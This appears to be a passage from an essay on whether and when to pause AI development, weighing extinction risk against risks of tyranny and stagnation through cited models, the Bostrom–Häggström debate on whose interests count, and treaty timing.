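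*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how much the benefit of a late pause depends on researchers learning something during it. The paper models a pause in which they learn nothing new. Waiting at a dangerous level of ability adds to the risk, but compute keeps growing, so the laboratory later passes through the next levels faster and spends less time exposed to their dangers. In this model, a pause that starts before about month 13 reduces the risk, and one that starts later increases it. The benefit of an early pause could vanish if moving faster made each level much more dangerous.

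A mass campaign is badly suited to either kind of timing because it is most likely to win when the public is angriest, perhaps after an accident or a wave of job losses, and that may not be when a pause would do the most good.

### Who counts?

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, whose welfare Bostrom's earlier work had emphasised. He also thinks the model misrepresents what living people want, because he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He dreads the thought of policymakers using Bostrom's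 paper.

Bostrom wrote in reply to similar criticism from readers that he would not defend the focus on existing people as the correct view, but thinks it deserves some weight within a more complicated one. He also writes in the paper that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Häggström had anticipated such a defence and thinks Bostrom is still responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

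Häggström's demand for consent is reasonable, but it also applies to a worldwide halt, which nobody has put to the world's population either. Old or seriously ill people might refuse to give up their only chance of a cure. Voters who regret a halt can still try to lift it, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction. That difference shrinks if the halt becomes permanent in practice.

Another reader argued that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on the faintest hope of immortality. A defender replied that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But people's survey answers don't show that they would be right to ignore everyone born after them.

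If future people count equally, the harm from delaying AI becomes almost negligible. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom calculated that from a utilitarian point of view, cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because so many people could live in the future. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes the resulting argument, that the benefit to future generations vastly outweighs any harm to people now alive, but disputes that utilitarians have to accept it. One reason is that AI systems that replaced humanity might have good lives of their own. If their welfare counts, human extinction would not leave the future empty.

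The long view also gives more weight to the risk of permanent tyranny, which would ruin as many future lives as extinction would prevent, so *b* rises towards 1. A tyranny that lasts fifty years counts for very little. With *b* near 1, the campaign in the worked example would break even at 1.5 points of permanent tyranny. It would be well worth running if only a third of the 2.5 points added in the first row were permanent, but not if all of them were. A pause that never ended could also be an existential catastrophe on this view, because humanity would never get the benefits of safe AI. Someone who cares mostly about future generations therefore has a strong reason to support a long pause and an equally strong reason to worry about whether it can end.

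### A century without AI

The world would still be in danger if AI were stopped. In his Astral Codex Ten essay on the pause debate, Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. Without AI, he thought there was a more than 50 per cent chance that within a hundred years people would be "dead or careening towards Venezuela". He thought synthetic biology was the most likely thing to kill them. If it didn't, he expected stagnation, falling birth rates, mob politics and rising totalitarianism to wear society down.

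The first figure covers the end of the world, while the second includes outcomes that people survive and sometimes reverse, such as countries becoming poor and badly governed. Alexander did not conclude that humanity should hurry, because he thought the dangers in the second figure would take a few generations to reach a crisis. He also thought short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to those dangers.

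Alexander's estimate can still give a rough limit on the length of a pause. A 50 per cent risk over a century is about 0.7 per cent a year if it is spread evenly. At that rate, a pause that cut extinction risk by 5 points would do more good than harm for about seven years, even if every bad outcome on his list were as bad as extinction. Many of those outcomes are much milder and most would come late in the century, so his assumptions imply a longer limit. Over a hundred years, though, the danger of having no AI would exceed the benefit.

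Under Alexander's forecast, totalitarianism belongs on both sides of the comparison, because a world without AI might drift towards it even if nobody had to enforce a ban. Barnett replied that it made little sense to take this drift seriously while dismissing the idea that governments worldwide might ban AI clumsily. Alexander partly conceded, saying that regulation might slow AI so much that civilisation lost the ability to make technical progress before anyone could build it. He thought this more likely than a global police state. If he is right, supporters of a long pause should worry more about ordinary bureaucratic delay than about repression.

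### A campaign, a law and a treaty

Someone can reasonably oppose a campaign and then vote for the law it produces. In the second row of the worked example, the campaign is not worth running because a victory would add 10 points of tyranny risk. But once the campaign has put a bill before the legislature, even a defeat would leave 1 point of added risk, so passing the bill would add only 9 points compared with rejecting it. If tyranny is half as bad as extinction, those 9 points count as 4.5, slightly less than the 5 points of extinction risk the bill would remove. A legislator who accepts these numbers should therefore vote for it.

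Legislators can also change the risks by amending the law. If an expiry date and outside oversight cut the added risk of tyranny from 10 points to 6, the law would clearly be worth passing. Campaigners have less control over the final text, so before they start, they have to allow for the chance that the law will be worse than the one they asked for.

A treaty can reduce the risk of extinction more than a national law can, because it also restrains rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two competing AI powers, and in its main version the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if they race and 6.7 per cent if both keep to a two-year pause. If AI's dangerous phase would last twice as long at full speed, the figures are 87 and 26 per cent. All these figures come from chosen assumptions, not measurements. With the value of *b* in the worked example, the first pair would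 justify signing the treaty even if it made lasting tyranny certain. If the risk from AI is instead 5 per cent, the AI researchers' median, a treaty that removed it completely would not be worth signing if it added more than 10 percentage points of tyranny risk.

The same model gives a reason to review a treaty early. After two years of full compliance, the weaker side needs under 6 months to catch up, down from 12. In the main version, the agreement holds only if the parties schedule a review by about month 19. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and recommend that leaders weigh the risks and benefits of different pause lengths separately.

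Governments may weigh these risks differently from their citizens. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a mutual moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's interests once the expected harm from losing control of AI exceeds the expected gains from supremacy. Citizens also have to consider how those enforcing the moratorium might harm them. A ruler may see new inspection and surveillance powers as a benefit, and could sign a treaty for that reason even if citizens would lose more from those powers than they gained in safety.
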